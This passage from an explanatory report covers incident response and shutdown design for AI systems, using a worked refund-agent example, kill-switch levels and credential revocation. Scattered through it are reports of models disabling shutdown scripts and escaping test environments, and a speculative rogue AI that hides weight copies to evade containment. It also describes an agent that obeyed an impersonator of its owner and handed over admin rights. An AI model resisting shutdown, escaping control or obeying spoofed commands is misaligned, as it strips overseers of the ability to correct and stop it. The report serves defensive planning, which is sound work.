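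Under the guide, providers report incidents of "Level 3 and above" immediately and less severe ones routinely. "Above" is ambiguous when a low number can mean a severe incident. Werner describes a critical case in the draft as "Grade 1", so "Level 3 and above" probably covers every level except the least severe. A reader who thought Level 4 was the most severe would not report a moderate incident immediately. Writing each level's name beside its number avoids the problem.

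Responders need amounts as well as factors to grade an accident. A December 2023 version of China's grading guide for network security incidents, *网络安全事件分级指南*, sets many such amounts, though the rules in force since November 2025 may differ. An incident reaches the top grade if, for example, it disrupts work and life for 30 per cent of a province's people, leaks the personal information of 100 million people, or causes a direct loss of 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The refund agent would take more than two weeks to lose that much. National thresholds like these are meant for national emergencies, and almost all of an ordinary operator's accidents fall below them.

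DORA, the European Union's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, sets thresholds closer to a single company's scale. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including effects on more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a financial impact above €100,000. The refund agent would exceed the financial threshold in about three hours.

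The retailer still has to write its own scale. It could grade an accident by the total loss it is projected to cause. A scale based on the loss so far would rate almost every accident as minor in its first minutes, when a quick response helps most.

| Level | Extra loss over 24 hours if nobody acts | Other grounds | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, particularly severe | Over $5 million | Danger to life or health | Chief executive |
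| 2, severe | $250,000 to $5 million | Leak of customers' personal data | Head of customer operations |
| 3, moderate | $25,000 to $250,000 | Customers wait more than a day for money the retailer owes them | Shift manager |
| 4, general | Under $25,000 | None | Duty analyst |

"Extra" means beyond the usual 2 per cent of errors, which cost $40 a minute. The faulty agent adds $560 a minute, or about $806,000 in 24 hours. This is therefore a Level 2 accident, even though the retailer has lost only a few thousand dollars when the alarm goes off.

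### The decision maker and the deputy

In *Deployment corrections*, a response framework for developers of frontier models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend giving the whole process one clear owner. They suggest a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's systems, typically around the clock, but accept that another team may suit a particular company better, as long as the company can say who is responsible. Kumakaw also calls for a single owner. The responders' other jobs in Kumakaw's slides include assembling teams, notifying executives and keeping one live document that everyone treats as the true record.

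The retailer's head of customer operations leads the response at Level 2. A business manager is a reasonable choice, since the hard decision is how long customers can wait for their money. The shift manager is the deputy and takes over if the head doesn't answer within two minutes. An engineer carries out the containment, a finance officer deals with the payment provider, and a communications officer keeps the record and writes to customers. The procedure should give names and phone numbers for each shift, not just job titles, because the person who usually holds a role may be unavailable.

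The procedure should also say what people may do without asking. At the retailer, the duty analyst may pause payments alone if neither the head nor the deputy answers within three minutes. A mistaken ten-minute pause delays 400 refunds, but if the analyst hesitates for ten minutes during a real fault, the retailer pays out 120 wrong ones, so pausing on suspicion does comparatively little harm. Pausing a hospital system that sorts emergency patients would be more harmful, and the same rule there would need a fallback that staff can start at once. Fewer people should be allowed to restart a system than to pause it, and at the retailer only the lead may do so.

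### Containment and the deployment corrections

Saving evidence before changing anything is harder when each minute costs $600. The retailer solves most of this in advance by having the alarm suspend log deletion. The engineer then only has to copy the agent's settings, its instructions and the returns policy it was reading. Choosing a first containment measure that leaves the model unchanged also helps.

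There is usually a choice of measures. O'Brien and colleagues were apparently the first to set out a full range of graded responses for frontier models already in use, although their list draws heavily on an appendix by Shevlane and colleagues from the same year. O'Brien and colleagues call these measures "deployment corrections" and sort them into five kinds.

| Kind of restriction | What the developer can do | Equivalent for the refund agent |
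|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain users or groups, or admit only an approved list | Serve only long-standing customers |
| Frequency | Cap prompts, calls, users or applications | Pay at most four refunds a minute |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, reset sessions, limit autonomy | Have an employee approve each refund |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, cut off tools | Let the agent answer questions but not pay |
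| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Switch the agent off |

Developers can combine these measures, and can set some to start automatically when a failure would move too fast for people to decide what to do. For the retailer, restricting users would achieve little, because the agent is misapplying the policy and long-standing customers would get wrong refunds too. Capping refunds at four a minute would cut the loss to $60 a minute, but nine out of ten customers would have to wait and the errors would continue. Cutting off the payment tool stops the loss and lets the agent keep answering customers' questions. Switching the agent off would not reduce the loss any further, and would lead to more phone calls.

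Two invented cases in the framework show when a partial measure is enough. In the first, a company raises the number of prompts that users may send per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists discover that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for several months for everyone except approved customers in critical services, such as energy. In the second case, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past another company's filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts, and withdraws the model entirely. The responses differ because an approved list is useful only while the operator can be confident about who is using each account.

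Fully withdrawing a model becomes harder as more businesses come to rely on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to shut down a model when doing so would break their customers' products and send those customers to a competitor. They therefore want developers to write the corrections into contracts and agree on fallbacks beforehand. The retailer is the customer in such a contract, and its procedure should also cover the possibility that its supplier restricts the model for reasons unrelated to refunds.

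The framework works only while the developer controls access to the model, so it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. The paper openly acknowledges this large gap.

Preset thresholds, one of the preparations it recommends, have since become common in policies for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese example from July 2025, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, with "yellow lines" that trigger stronger protection and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release. These lines concern what a model can do, such as helping someone spread a pathogen, so they would not help with refunds. AIR, the framework that builds containment into an agent's working loop, would suit the retailer better. Much of the other work since 2025 deals with systems that have escaped control.

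### The first hour

The retailer's first hour runs from the alarm at 09:10 to 10:10. The last column counts all wrong refunds since 09:00.

| Time | Who acts | What they do | Wrong refunds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Duty analyst | Finds six errors in a sample of 20 and raises the alarm, which suspends the deletion of logs | 120 |
| 09:12 | Duty analyst | Confirms the errors against order records and calls the head of customer operations, who does not answer | 144 |
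| 09:14 | Shift manager | Takes over as deputy, sets Level 2 and orders a stop to payments | 168 |
| 09:15 | Engineer | Copies the agent's settings, instructions and returns policy | 180 |
| 09:17 | Engineer | Withdraws the agent's permission to pay; new requests go into a queue | 204 |
| 09:20 | Finance officer | Confirms that no new refunds are leaving and asks the payment provider to hold those still in progress | 204 |
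| 09:30 | Communications officer | Informs executives, lawyers and the model's supplier, and tells customers that refunds may take a day | 204 |
| 09:40 | Shift manager | Starts the fallback | 204 |
| 10:10 | Shift manager | Reviews the level and the queue, and sets the time of the next review | 204 |

The accident has cost at most $10,200, less whatever the payment provider manages to hold.

The fallback is the weakest part of the plan. Customers request 2,400 refunds an hour. At three minutes each, processing them by hand would take 120 employees, and the retailer has 30. It therefore needs a simple rule that runs without the language model, such as paying automatically when the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel and the order is less than 30 days old. If this rule settles three quarters of the requests, the 30 employees can handle the remaining 600 an hour, but they would have no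 time for the backlog. The rule has to be written and tested beforehand, because nobody can do that at 09:40.

Notification goes to everyone who has to act or might be harmed, and legal reporting deadlines may apply at the same time. In the cases described by O'Brien and colleagues, the company alerts all its customers but contacts critical ones first, so that they can switch to another system or to human operators. The first message should say what has happened and what the recipient should do. It should not guess at the cause, since the sender may later have to withdraw the guess.

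### Diagnosis, return to service and review

Diagnosis starts once the loss has stopped. The engineers can run saved requests through a copy of the agent, first with the new returns policy and then with the old one. If the errors disappear with the old policy, the new one is the likely cause, though the same request can produce different answers, so a few runs are weak evidence.

Recovery means repairing the damage as well as fixing the agent. The retailer could ask about 200 customers to return $50 each, but some spent the money in good faith, and writing to customers and arguing with them may cost more than $10,200. Writing off the loss is probably sensible. A bank that had wrongly refused 200 loans could not do the same, because its customers would have suffered the loss.

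The TC260 guide places service testing after recovery, and the retailer needs to decide what counts as passing. It could let the agent propose 200 refunds, have employees check every one, and restore the agent's permission to pay only if seven or fewer are wrong. An agent back at its usual 2 per cent error rate would pass about 95 times in 100, while one with a 6 per cent error rate would pass about eight times in 100. At three minutes per check, the test would take one person ten hours, or the team of 30 people 20 minutes. The agent might then pay four refunds a minute for a day before returning to full speed.

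In the review, the team asks why the alarm took ten minutes, whether the deputy had the right information, and why one employee could load a new policy without a test. Under the TC260 guide, providers also regularly run evaluations and exercises and keep an organised record of what they learn.

Written records of these procedures have a legal use in China. In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. It found that most operators still focused on making the model say fewer wrong things, and lacked verifiable control over where outputs and data went and how people used them. It added that a company offering a public service on top of a registered model must complete its own registration and safety assessment. The bureau also warned that a rule is worthless in an inspection if nobody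 can prove it was carried out, and may even count as evidence of mismanagement. An operator that adopts the voluntary guide on paper but never holds the drills could therefore end up worse off.

### When control is already lost

All these steps assume the agent stays stopped once the engineer stops it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that kept working after a shutdown command by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models broke out of test environments and into real outside systems.

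Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is a plan for much larger cases of this sort. It covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It offers a response only for the extremely costly cases. The impossible ones require work in advance, such as installing hardware that rejects unauthorised commands, so that regaining control becomes possible, even if costly.

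The response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, systems may interact faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Nothing resists the responders, and breaking the connection ends the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for this case, which are automatic cut-offs installed beforehand and easy to reset, like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. If the breaker fails, the system should be left disconnected. In an adversarial case, the AI works against the responders and adapts. The responders take deliberate steps of increasing severity, with authorisation from increasingly higher levels, and keep each step in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

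Accidents fall into three classes of severity. Class 0 needs only measures at a single data centre, such as isolating the system. Class 1 justifies restrictions on critical infrastructure, including shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 justifies emergency shutdowns of power and production, which could cut billions of people off from food, water and medical care.

These classes are less useful for grading incidents than the retailer's crude dollar amounts, because Gruetzemacher defines each class by the response it justifies. A minister would have to decide whether an incident justifies cutting the power before being able to classify it. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, although Class 2 requires extremely confident verification, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges may be impossible to get quickly.

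It is also hard to tell a cascade from an attack. Gruetzemacher notes that deeply embedded systems can produce behaviour that looks adversarial without any intent behind it. If responders reset a circuit breaker too early, they could release an adversary, but treating every cascade as an attack could keep a hospital offline for days. Assuming an attack seems right for a system that has already resisted an attempt to stop it, but excessive for most others.

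The framework's most practical rule is to neutralise the threat before lifting containment. If the system can still restart, the response may have to begin again. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides copies of its weights on consumer devices and reactivates when the news reports that restrictions are easing. That scenario is speculative, but the rule also applies to a refund agent. Before the retailer restores the agent's permission to pay, the engineer has to cancel any refunds it scheduled during the fault. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnostics, which is similar to the trial of 200 supervised refunds.

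### Slow harms that never become an event

Unlike the refund accident, many harms from machine learning have no starting time, rate or end. Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation rules built around events will systematically miss these harms. They drew on rules from public health, finance and existing AI law to write a framework of eight criteria. They then applied it to ten cases, escalating five, issuing a lesser alert for two and discarding three.

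The framework worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small incidents. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of people an hour. A single image might score two or three on a five-point scale, below the threshold of four. The case qualified only because one criterion lets assessors grade incidents with a shared cause together. The researchers found no such provision in California's SB 53, which refers to "a single incident".

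Even grouping did not fully solve the problem. The Grok case and a case of psychological harm from chatbots each scored three in several categories, but neither reached four in any category when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. The results still list both as escalated, so judgement must have played a part. The test is good evidence that event-based criteria can fail in this way, but because the researchers designed the framework, chose the cases and decided the outcomes themselves, it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

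Some harms are so constant that grouping them makes no sense. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition", an ongoing harm with no clear beginning or end. Nobody has to act on such a harm unless it counts as an incident, but counting it as one sets off an alarm that never stops and that people learn to ignore.

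The retailer's severity scale has the same defect. It counts only losses beyond the usual 2 per cent of errors, so it assigns no level to those usual errors, which cost $57,600 a day. In two weeks they cost as much as the fault would have cost in a full day without a response. If the scale counted them in full, every ordinary day would be a Level 3 accident.

Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, as banks had to agree on categories of losses before they could monitor them this way. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model Claude,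 so their figures can't be added or compared.

The retailer could set a tolerance of a 3 per cent weekly error rate and separately check whether wrong decisions fall mainly on one group of customers. The bank from the earlier example could track the gap in approval rates between districts, and the video service could track the share of teenagers' viewing time that goes to clips about self-harm. These measures don't require anyone to prove that the system caused a particular person's injury, which is usually impossible for a single conversation or clip.

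A trigger based on change can also miss harm that has been constant. If the recommender has served self-harm clips to depressed teenagers at the same rate since its launch, there is no abnormal change to detect. The Bank of England's rules on operational resilience, which Gomez and colleagues also cite, require firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. An operator of a machine learning system could likewise set a fixed ceiling on harm, alongside the alarm for sudden change. Setting the ceiling means deciding how many harmed teenagers are too many, and a company that decides this alone has an interest in choosing a high number.

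## How manual intervention and shutdown are built

A limit on harm is useful only if someone can change the system's behavior once the harm exceeds it. Researchers call this control. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. The loop matters because people will notice a failed intervention only if they keep monitoring the system.

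### Six ways to intervene

Shutdown is the best-known intervention, but for many accidents a milder one does less damage.

| Intervention | What the person does | Example | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Allows or refuses an action before it happens | An employee confirms every refund above $500 | Time and information to judge each case |
| Overriding | Replaces one output while the system keeps running | A loan officer grants a loan that the scoring model refused | Authority to disagree with the system |
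| Taking over | Does the system's work in its place | A safety driver takes the wheel | Time to grasp the situation, and practice |
| Pausing | Holds the system so that it can resume from the same point | An engineer holds all outgoing refunds | Somewhere to keep the waiting work |
| Rolling back | Restores an earlier version | OpenAI restores the earlier GPT-4o | A saved version without the fault |
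| Shutting down | Ends the system's operation | A clinic takes its chatbot offline | A fallback |

Manual intervention and shutdown mechanisms all need a signal that people can see, someone with the authority to act, a control that works and enough time. Most also need a fallback for the work the system no longer does. If a receptionist at the clinic sees the chatbot give dangerous advice but only an outside web agency can take it down, the receptionist has the signal but not the control. Waymo's remote assistant in Michigan had the authority and a working control, but misjudged the situation the car had sent a query about.

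People may not press a stop button even when it is marked and within reach. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when an escalator caught a man's shirt and the shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but people probably hesitate when nobody has told them that stopping the machine is their job.

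Workplaces can decide in advance who may order a shutdown. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the unit's qualified operator order one. The retailer's rule goes further by letting a duty analyst pause payments without anyone else's approval.

Some agents can keep acting while a person decides whether to approve an action, even though nothing is supposed to happen until the person agrees. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval in six open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests were small programs with no language model, and each logged exactly when actions took place. In all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, the pause held only the branch of work that had requested approval. A second action started in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. A refund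 agent built this way could request approval to pay $900 and, in the same step, email the customer that the money was on its way.

Khan also found actions that ran twice after a restart, and others that went through after the caller had cancelled the run or seen it time out, although not every framework had every fault. With real language models driving one unmodified framework, an action got past the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The everyday rate is probably much lower. On a more natural set of customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so no action got past the pause. The fault is still serious, because an operator who clicks "reject" will believe that nothing happened.

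### Emergency stops and the safe state

Machinery standards define a category 0 stop, which cuts the machine's power at once, and a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting power. Escalators need both kinds of stop. An ordinary "glide stop" slows the steps over as much as 60 inches, about a metre and a half, so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button acts immediately and can itself injure riders, but that risk is justified when the steps are strangling someone.

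Stopping a chemical plant immediately may be the more dangerous choice, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control and an abrupt halt can release them. Plants therefore have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that brings the process to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Often, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state, so a broken wire causes an unnecessary shutdown rather than preventing a necessary one.

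Killing a running program is the software equivalent of cutting the power. In a controlled stop, the program stops accepting new work, finishes or cancels each job in progress, saves its records and then ends. For the refund agent, the engineer should cut off payments immediately but can let the agent finish its current conversations with customers. For a model that scores loan applications overnight, a controlled stop is nearly always better, since killing it halfway could leave some applications with new scores and others with none.

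Designers can find the safe state by checking what the surrounding equipment or software does when the system's output is missing. The bank's software might treat a missing score as a refusal, and changing that default is part of building the stop, even though the default is set outside the model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report, describes three designs that keep a system safe when its machine learning part fails.

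One option is a backup that does not use AI. It can be a simpler controller or a "null action", such as switching the power off. A null action works only where doing nothing is safe, so it can pause refunds for an hour or so but cannot be used on a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

Another option is a supervisor, a conventional program that keeps the model's output within a safe range. The range is hard to set because tight limits make the model behave like the supervisor, which removes the reason for using a model. If the retailer limited its agent to refunds that the simple fallback rule would pay anyway, the agent would add little.

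Several models can also vote on each output. Copies of one model would make the same errors, so voting helps only if the models fail on different inputs. The technical report therefore suggests using different teams, training data and hardware.

Whichever design the engineers choose, the system has to be able to reach the safe state from wherever it is when the monitor reacts. Limits for physical systems therefore need a margin for delay and stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, and each second of delay before braking adds another 20 metres. With a one-second delay, the car needs 60 metres, so a monitor that raises the alarm when an obstacle is 50 metres away is ten metres too late, even if it has recognised the obstacle correctly.

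### Why the stop must be independent

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, as Perez recounts, so a shutdown mechanism must not rely on the model's cooperation. A language model produces only text, including requests to use a tool, and an ordinary program carries out those requests. An engineer can halt that program by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

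Khan puts the stop outside the agent because the framework's own controls are the part that fails. Every action must pass through a separate gate before it takes effect. The gate holds actions while a person decides, drops rejected ones, blocks duplicates after a restart and refuses anything that arrives after a cancellation. In tests, it blocked every violation on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. It protects only what passes through it, so an agent that can also write to a shared folder can bypass it.

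The monitor must also be independent of the system it watches. If it uses machine learning itself, the designers have to justify treating it as separate, since two models trained on the same data may miss the same fault. The retailer's alarm compares refunds with order records that the agent cannot alter, which is much stronger than relying on the agent's own account of why it paid. Simpler components need independence too. A stop button on a web page is useless if the page runs on the server that has frozen, or if staff have to log in through the service that is down.

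Attackers can also target a separate stop. In 2017, investigators found malicious software written to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) object to the kill-switch bills of 2026 partly because, they argue, a compulsory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. Their worry seems well founded for a remote switch that covers thousands of systems, but it applies much less to a retailer's ability to withdraw its own agent's permission to pay.

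Stop commands need authentication for the same reason. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. A mechanism that is outside the agent, and that the agent cannot influence, should check who sent a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

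### Where a system can be stopped

Stops can act at many levels, from the electricity supply to a single feature in an app. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET analysis, describes each level by its "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch, and by the actions available there. The intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Most levels offer both narrow and blunt actions. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume the intervention owner has prepared.

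| Level | Who holds the control | How fast it acts | What else it cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Operator | Seconds | Little beyond the feature itself |
| Agent's tools and credentials | Operator, and the services that accept the credentials | Seconds to minutes | Other jobs that use the same credentials |
| Model service | The model's provider | Minutes for one account; up to a day for a change to the whole service | Possibly every customer of the model |
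| Network | Operator, cloud company or internet provider | Minutes, once someone knows the address | Everything else at the blocked addresses |
| Chip | Data centre operator, or whoever renews the chip's licence | Seconds to disconnect it; days or weeks if a licence has to run out | All work on that chip |
| Data centre | Data centre operator or electricity company | Minutes, or longer for an orderly shutdown | Every customer in the building |

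At the application level, developers can put a single behaviour behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it off without a new software release. Unleash, a company that sells such flags, gives the example of an agent issuing unintended refunds. It concedes that an agent escaping its test environment is a different problem.

Cutting off an agent's tools and credentials is usually the best first step in stopping it, as it was for the retailer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved. The company says the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

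Agents often hand work to other agents, so revocation must also cover those agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. A copy of the agent made outside this chain of credentials holds no such credential, so revocation does not affect it. Services in the scheme would refuse to deal with the copy, but other services might not.

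Most operators do not control the model service they use. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for stop rights in their contracts. Providers may also be unable to cut off one group of users without withdrawing a model from everyone. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

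On the network, staff can block one address or cut the connections between many. This works against an attacker who uses a commercial model from a known address, but less well against an agent, because the program that runs the agent may retry through another tool or channel. Cloud services also share addresses among customers, so a block can affect customers who aren't involved.

Chip-level stops are mostly proposals, apart from disconnecting the hardware by hand. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (James Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit works as a dead man's switch, letting essential parts of the chip run only if the circuit has recently received authorisation. Petrie prefers this to an "off" signal because no signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

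This design reverses the usual default, because the chip stops unless someone renews its licence. However, stopping it this way is slow. If a licence lasts 30 days and the decision to stop comes at a random moment, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. Shorter licences stop it sooner but need more frequent renewals, and each missed renewal causes an outage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to tampering and the privacy of chip owners as unsolved problems. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposes this kind of licensing. It describes a narrower mechanism, which would only keep buyers from combining many exported chips into a supercomputer, as much less controversial.

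*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates data centre restrictions as technically ready and gives chip mechanisms its lowest grade, meaning that no working prototypes exist. Cutting a data centre's power is still a poor first choice, because it can corrupt the logs that investigators will need.

Shutting down one level doesn't stop everything. An operator's program can still carry out instructions it has already received after the provider shuts off the model, and the model keeps serving other customers if only the operator's program is shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone ordering a stop should first establish where the incident comes from, which is the least disruptive action that would halt it, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. An operator can answer most of these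 questions in advance. For the retailer, the incident comes from the returns process, the least disruptive action is revoking the permission to pay, the engineer on shift can do that, and checking the payment ledger for new refunds verifies that it worked.

### What each minute costs

A simple formula shows which part of a response is worth improving:

**harm = harm rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + harm already under way**

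For the retailer's first hour, it gives $600 × (10 + 4 + 3) = $10,200. Suppose a less prepared retailer takes 20 minutes to detect the fault, 15 to find someone willing to decide and 5 to carry out the stop. Its agent also works ahead of the payment system, so 200 refunds approved under the faulty policy are waiting when the stop takes effect, and they still go out. About 30 per cent of them, or 60, are wrong, which adds $3,000.

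| | Slow response | Automatic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect, decide and stop | 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 minutes | 4 minutes in total |
| Loss during that time | $24,000 | $2,400 |
| Loss from the queue | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $27,000 | $5,400 |
| Share due to the queue | 11% | 56% |

The automatic limit could count refunds for parcels that the warehouse has not scanned. A missing scan does not prove that a refund is wrong, so it is not enough reason to block a single payment, but a sudden rise in such refunds is a good reason to withdraw the agent's permission to pay and call a person. The limit removes most of the time spent deciding, which alone cost $9,000 in the slow response.

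The queue holds as many refunds as the agent pays in five minutes. Once the response takes less than five minutes, cancelling the queue therefore saves more than responding faster. Cutting the response from four minutes to two saves $1,200, while cancelling the queue saves $3,000.

Perez's proposed legal remedy for harm already under way is to delay when certain actions become final. A bank would hold a transfer before settlement, and a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time. If the retailer held every approved refund for ten minutes and a stop cancelled all held refunds, the retailer would lose no money during the four-minute response. Customers would get their money ten minutes later, which few would notice. Delaying an alarm in an intensive care ward would be dangerous, and Perez would exempt such cases.

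The formula assumes a constant rate of harm, but fast stops are worth most when harm spreads. If the loss started at $600 a minute and doubled every ten minutes, as it might when customers tell each other that they can get money this way, the 40-minute response would cost about $130,000, not counting the queue, and the four-minute response about $2,800.

When a system causes harm slowly, the total harm depends mostly on how long it goes unnoticed. If the bank's model wrongly refuses ten loans a day and nobody notices for 400 days, 4,000 people have lost out, and it hardly matters whether shutting the model down then takes five minutes or five hours. Such a bank should therefore spend its money on detection.

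The formula also leaves out the harm caused by stopping the system. That harm is small for refunds, but for a hospital it could be the largest term. An operator should estimate it before setting any automatic limit.

### Tasks left half done

Queued refunds are an easy example of unfinished work because the retailer can see them. An agent that has run for days may have scheduled jobs, delegated tasks and made reservations with several companies. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a transaction goes through despite all the usual signs of a successful stop. The controller receives confirmation that it has cancelled the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees that the program has ended. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message, and a program there turns it into a completed transaction.

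Deleting that remote program would prevent the transaction, but the program may also be working for someone else under a separate, valid authorisation. Zhu and Wang's system therefore closes the old authorisation instead, so that nothing new can come from it. Every service that can carry out an action then puts up a "fence", which blocks requests that depend on the closed authorisation. Each service also accounts for what it accepted before the fence went up, and the messages one service sent have to match those another received. Work with a second valid authorisation may continue under that one.

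The procedure has three possible results: no action can still come from the old authorisation, some known work is still active, or the evidence is incomplete and the result is "indeterminate". Running out of time never counts as success, which is a good rule for any operator. If an operator sends a stop command and hears nothing back, the result is indeterminate and the response should stay open.

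In tests, runs that relied on cancellation alone, or closed the authorisation without fences, let a scheduled action through. Runs with both measures rejected it, and all 17 test cases gave the expected result. No outside provider took part, so the tests support the logic of the method but provide little evidence about whether payment companies and cloud services would build the fences. If a service offers no way to query, block or confirm its pending work, the result remains indeterminate permanently. Until such services change, the retailer's finance officer will have to telephone the payment provider and compare lists.

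### Fallbacks that work without AI

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misdescribes the problem because stopping a system is something institutions do, not a device. The law must specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. It should also provide for stops that fail or come too late, an approach Perez takes from climate policy, which includes both emissions cuts and sea walls.

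The proposed law would require makers of physical equipment to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account.

The oven's stop button does not need the authentication required for other commands, because a person has to be in the kitchen to press it, which limits misuse far better than a display name does. Stopping the oven also hurts no one. The argument is weaker for machines that are dangerous to stop, such as a chemical reactor, where a public button would be a hazard. It does not apply to a scoring model, which has no physical location where a person must be present to stop it.

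The other main proposal would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of essential services during an AI interruption, enough to sort emergency patients, authorise payments or keep water running. Perez gives the example of an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and people need water in the meantime. According to Perez, existing continuity rules for American hospitals, banks and power companies cover emergency operation and recovery, but none requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI.

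A minimum is a sensible target because full replacement is usually impossible. The retailer's staff can handle only a quarter of normal demand by hand. A hospital could similarly calculate how many patients its nurses can care for manually, and would then have to keep enough nurses practiced in doing so. That costs money every year for an emergency that may never happen, which is probably why Perez wants a legal duty instead of leaving it to each hospital. Institutions should also keep copies of essential records offline, where no agent can reach them, and test that they can restore them.

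A fallback can depend on the same things as the system it replaces. Two chatbots from different vendors may run on one provider's model, and if the provider withdrew it, both would stop working. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that whole countries have a similar problem, since even a European-owned service may run on American chips, software, models or updates. An operator that wants a fallback it can rely on has to trace these dependencies down to the model and the cloud company, and then try running without them.

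### Copies of open-weight models

All these controls work only if someone can find the system and has power over it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies after release. A rollback reaches only users who choose to install the older version.

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own server, such as a clinic, can stop, replace or restore the model without asking a supplier. Copies held by others are harder to control. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, as long as an AI system is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they doubt that anyone could find every copy and are unsure whether shutdown is feasible. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons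 to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also disable the hospitals, water pumps and payment systems that the shutdown was meant to protect.

Short of that, services can refuse to deal with agents that lack valid credentials, and cloud companies can check who is renting their computers. These measures limit what a copy can do and how far it can spread, but they don't stop it from running. Sites that distribute models could take down a dangerous model, which would slow further copying. However, Perez reviewed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found no stop provision addressed to such sites.

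Other measures would have to be in place before a model is released. A developer might one day produce models that run only on particular hardware, but Barnett and colleagues give this idea their lowest readiness grade. They rate restricting the open release of high-risk models as technically ready, since it needs no new technology. However, someone would have to judge a model's dangers before anyone has seen it cause an accident, and the restriction would give up the benefits of open release, including the clinic's control over its own chatbot.

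## Case reports from trading and driverless cars

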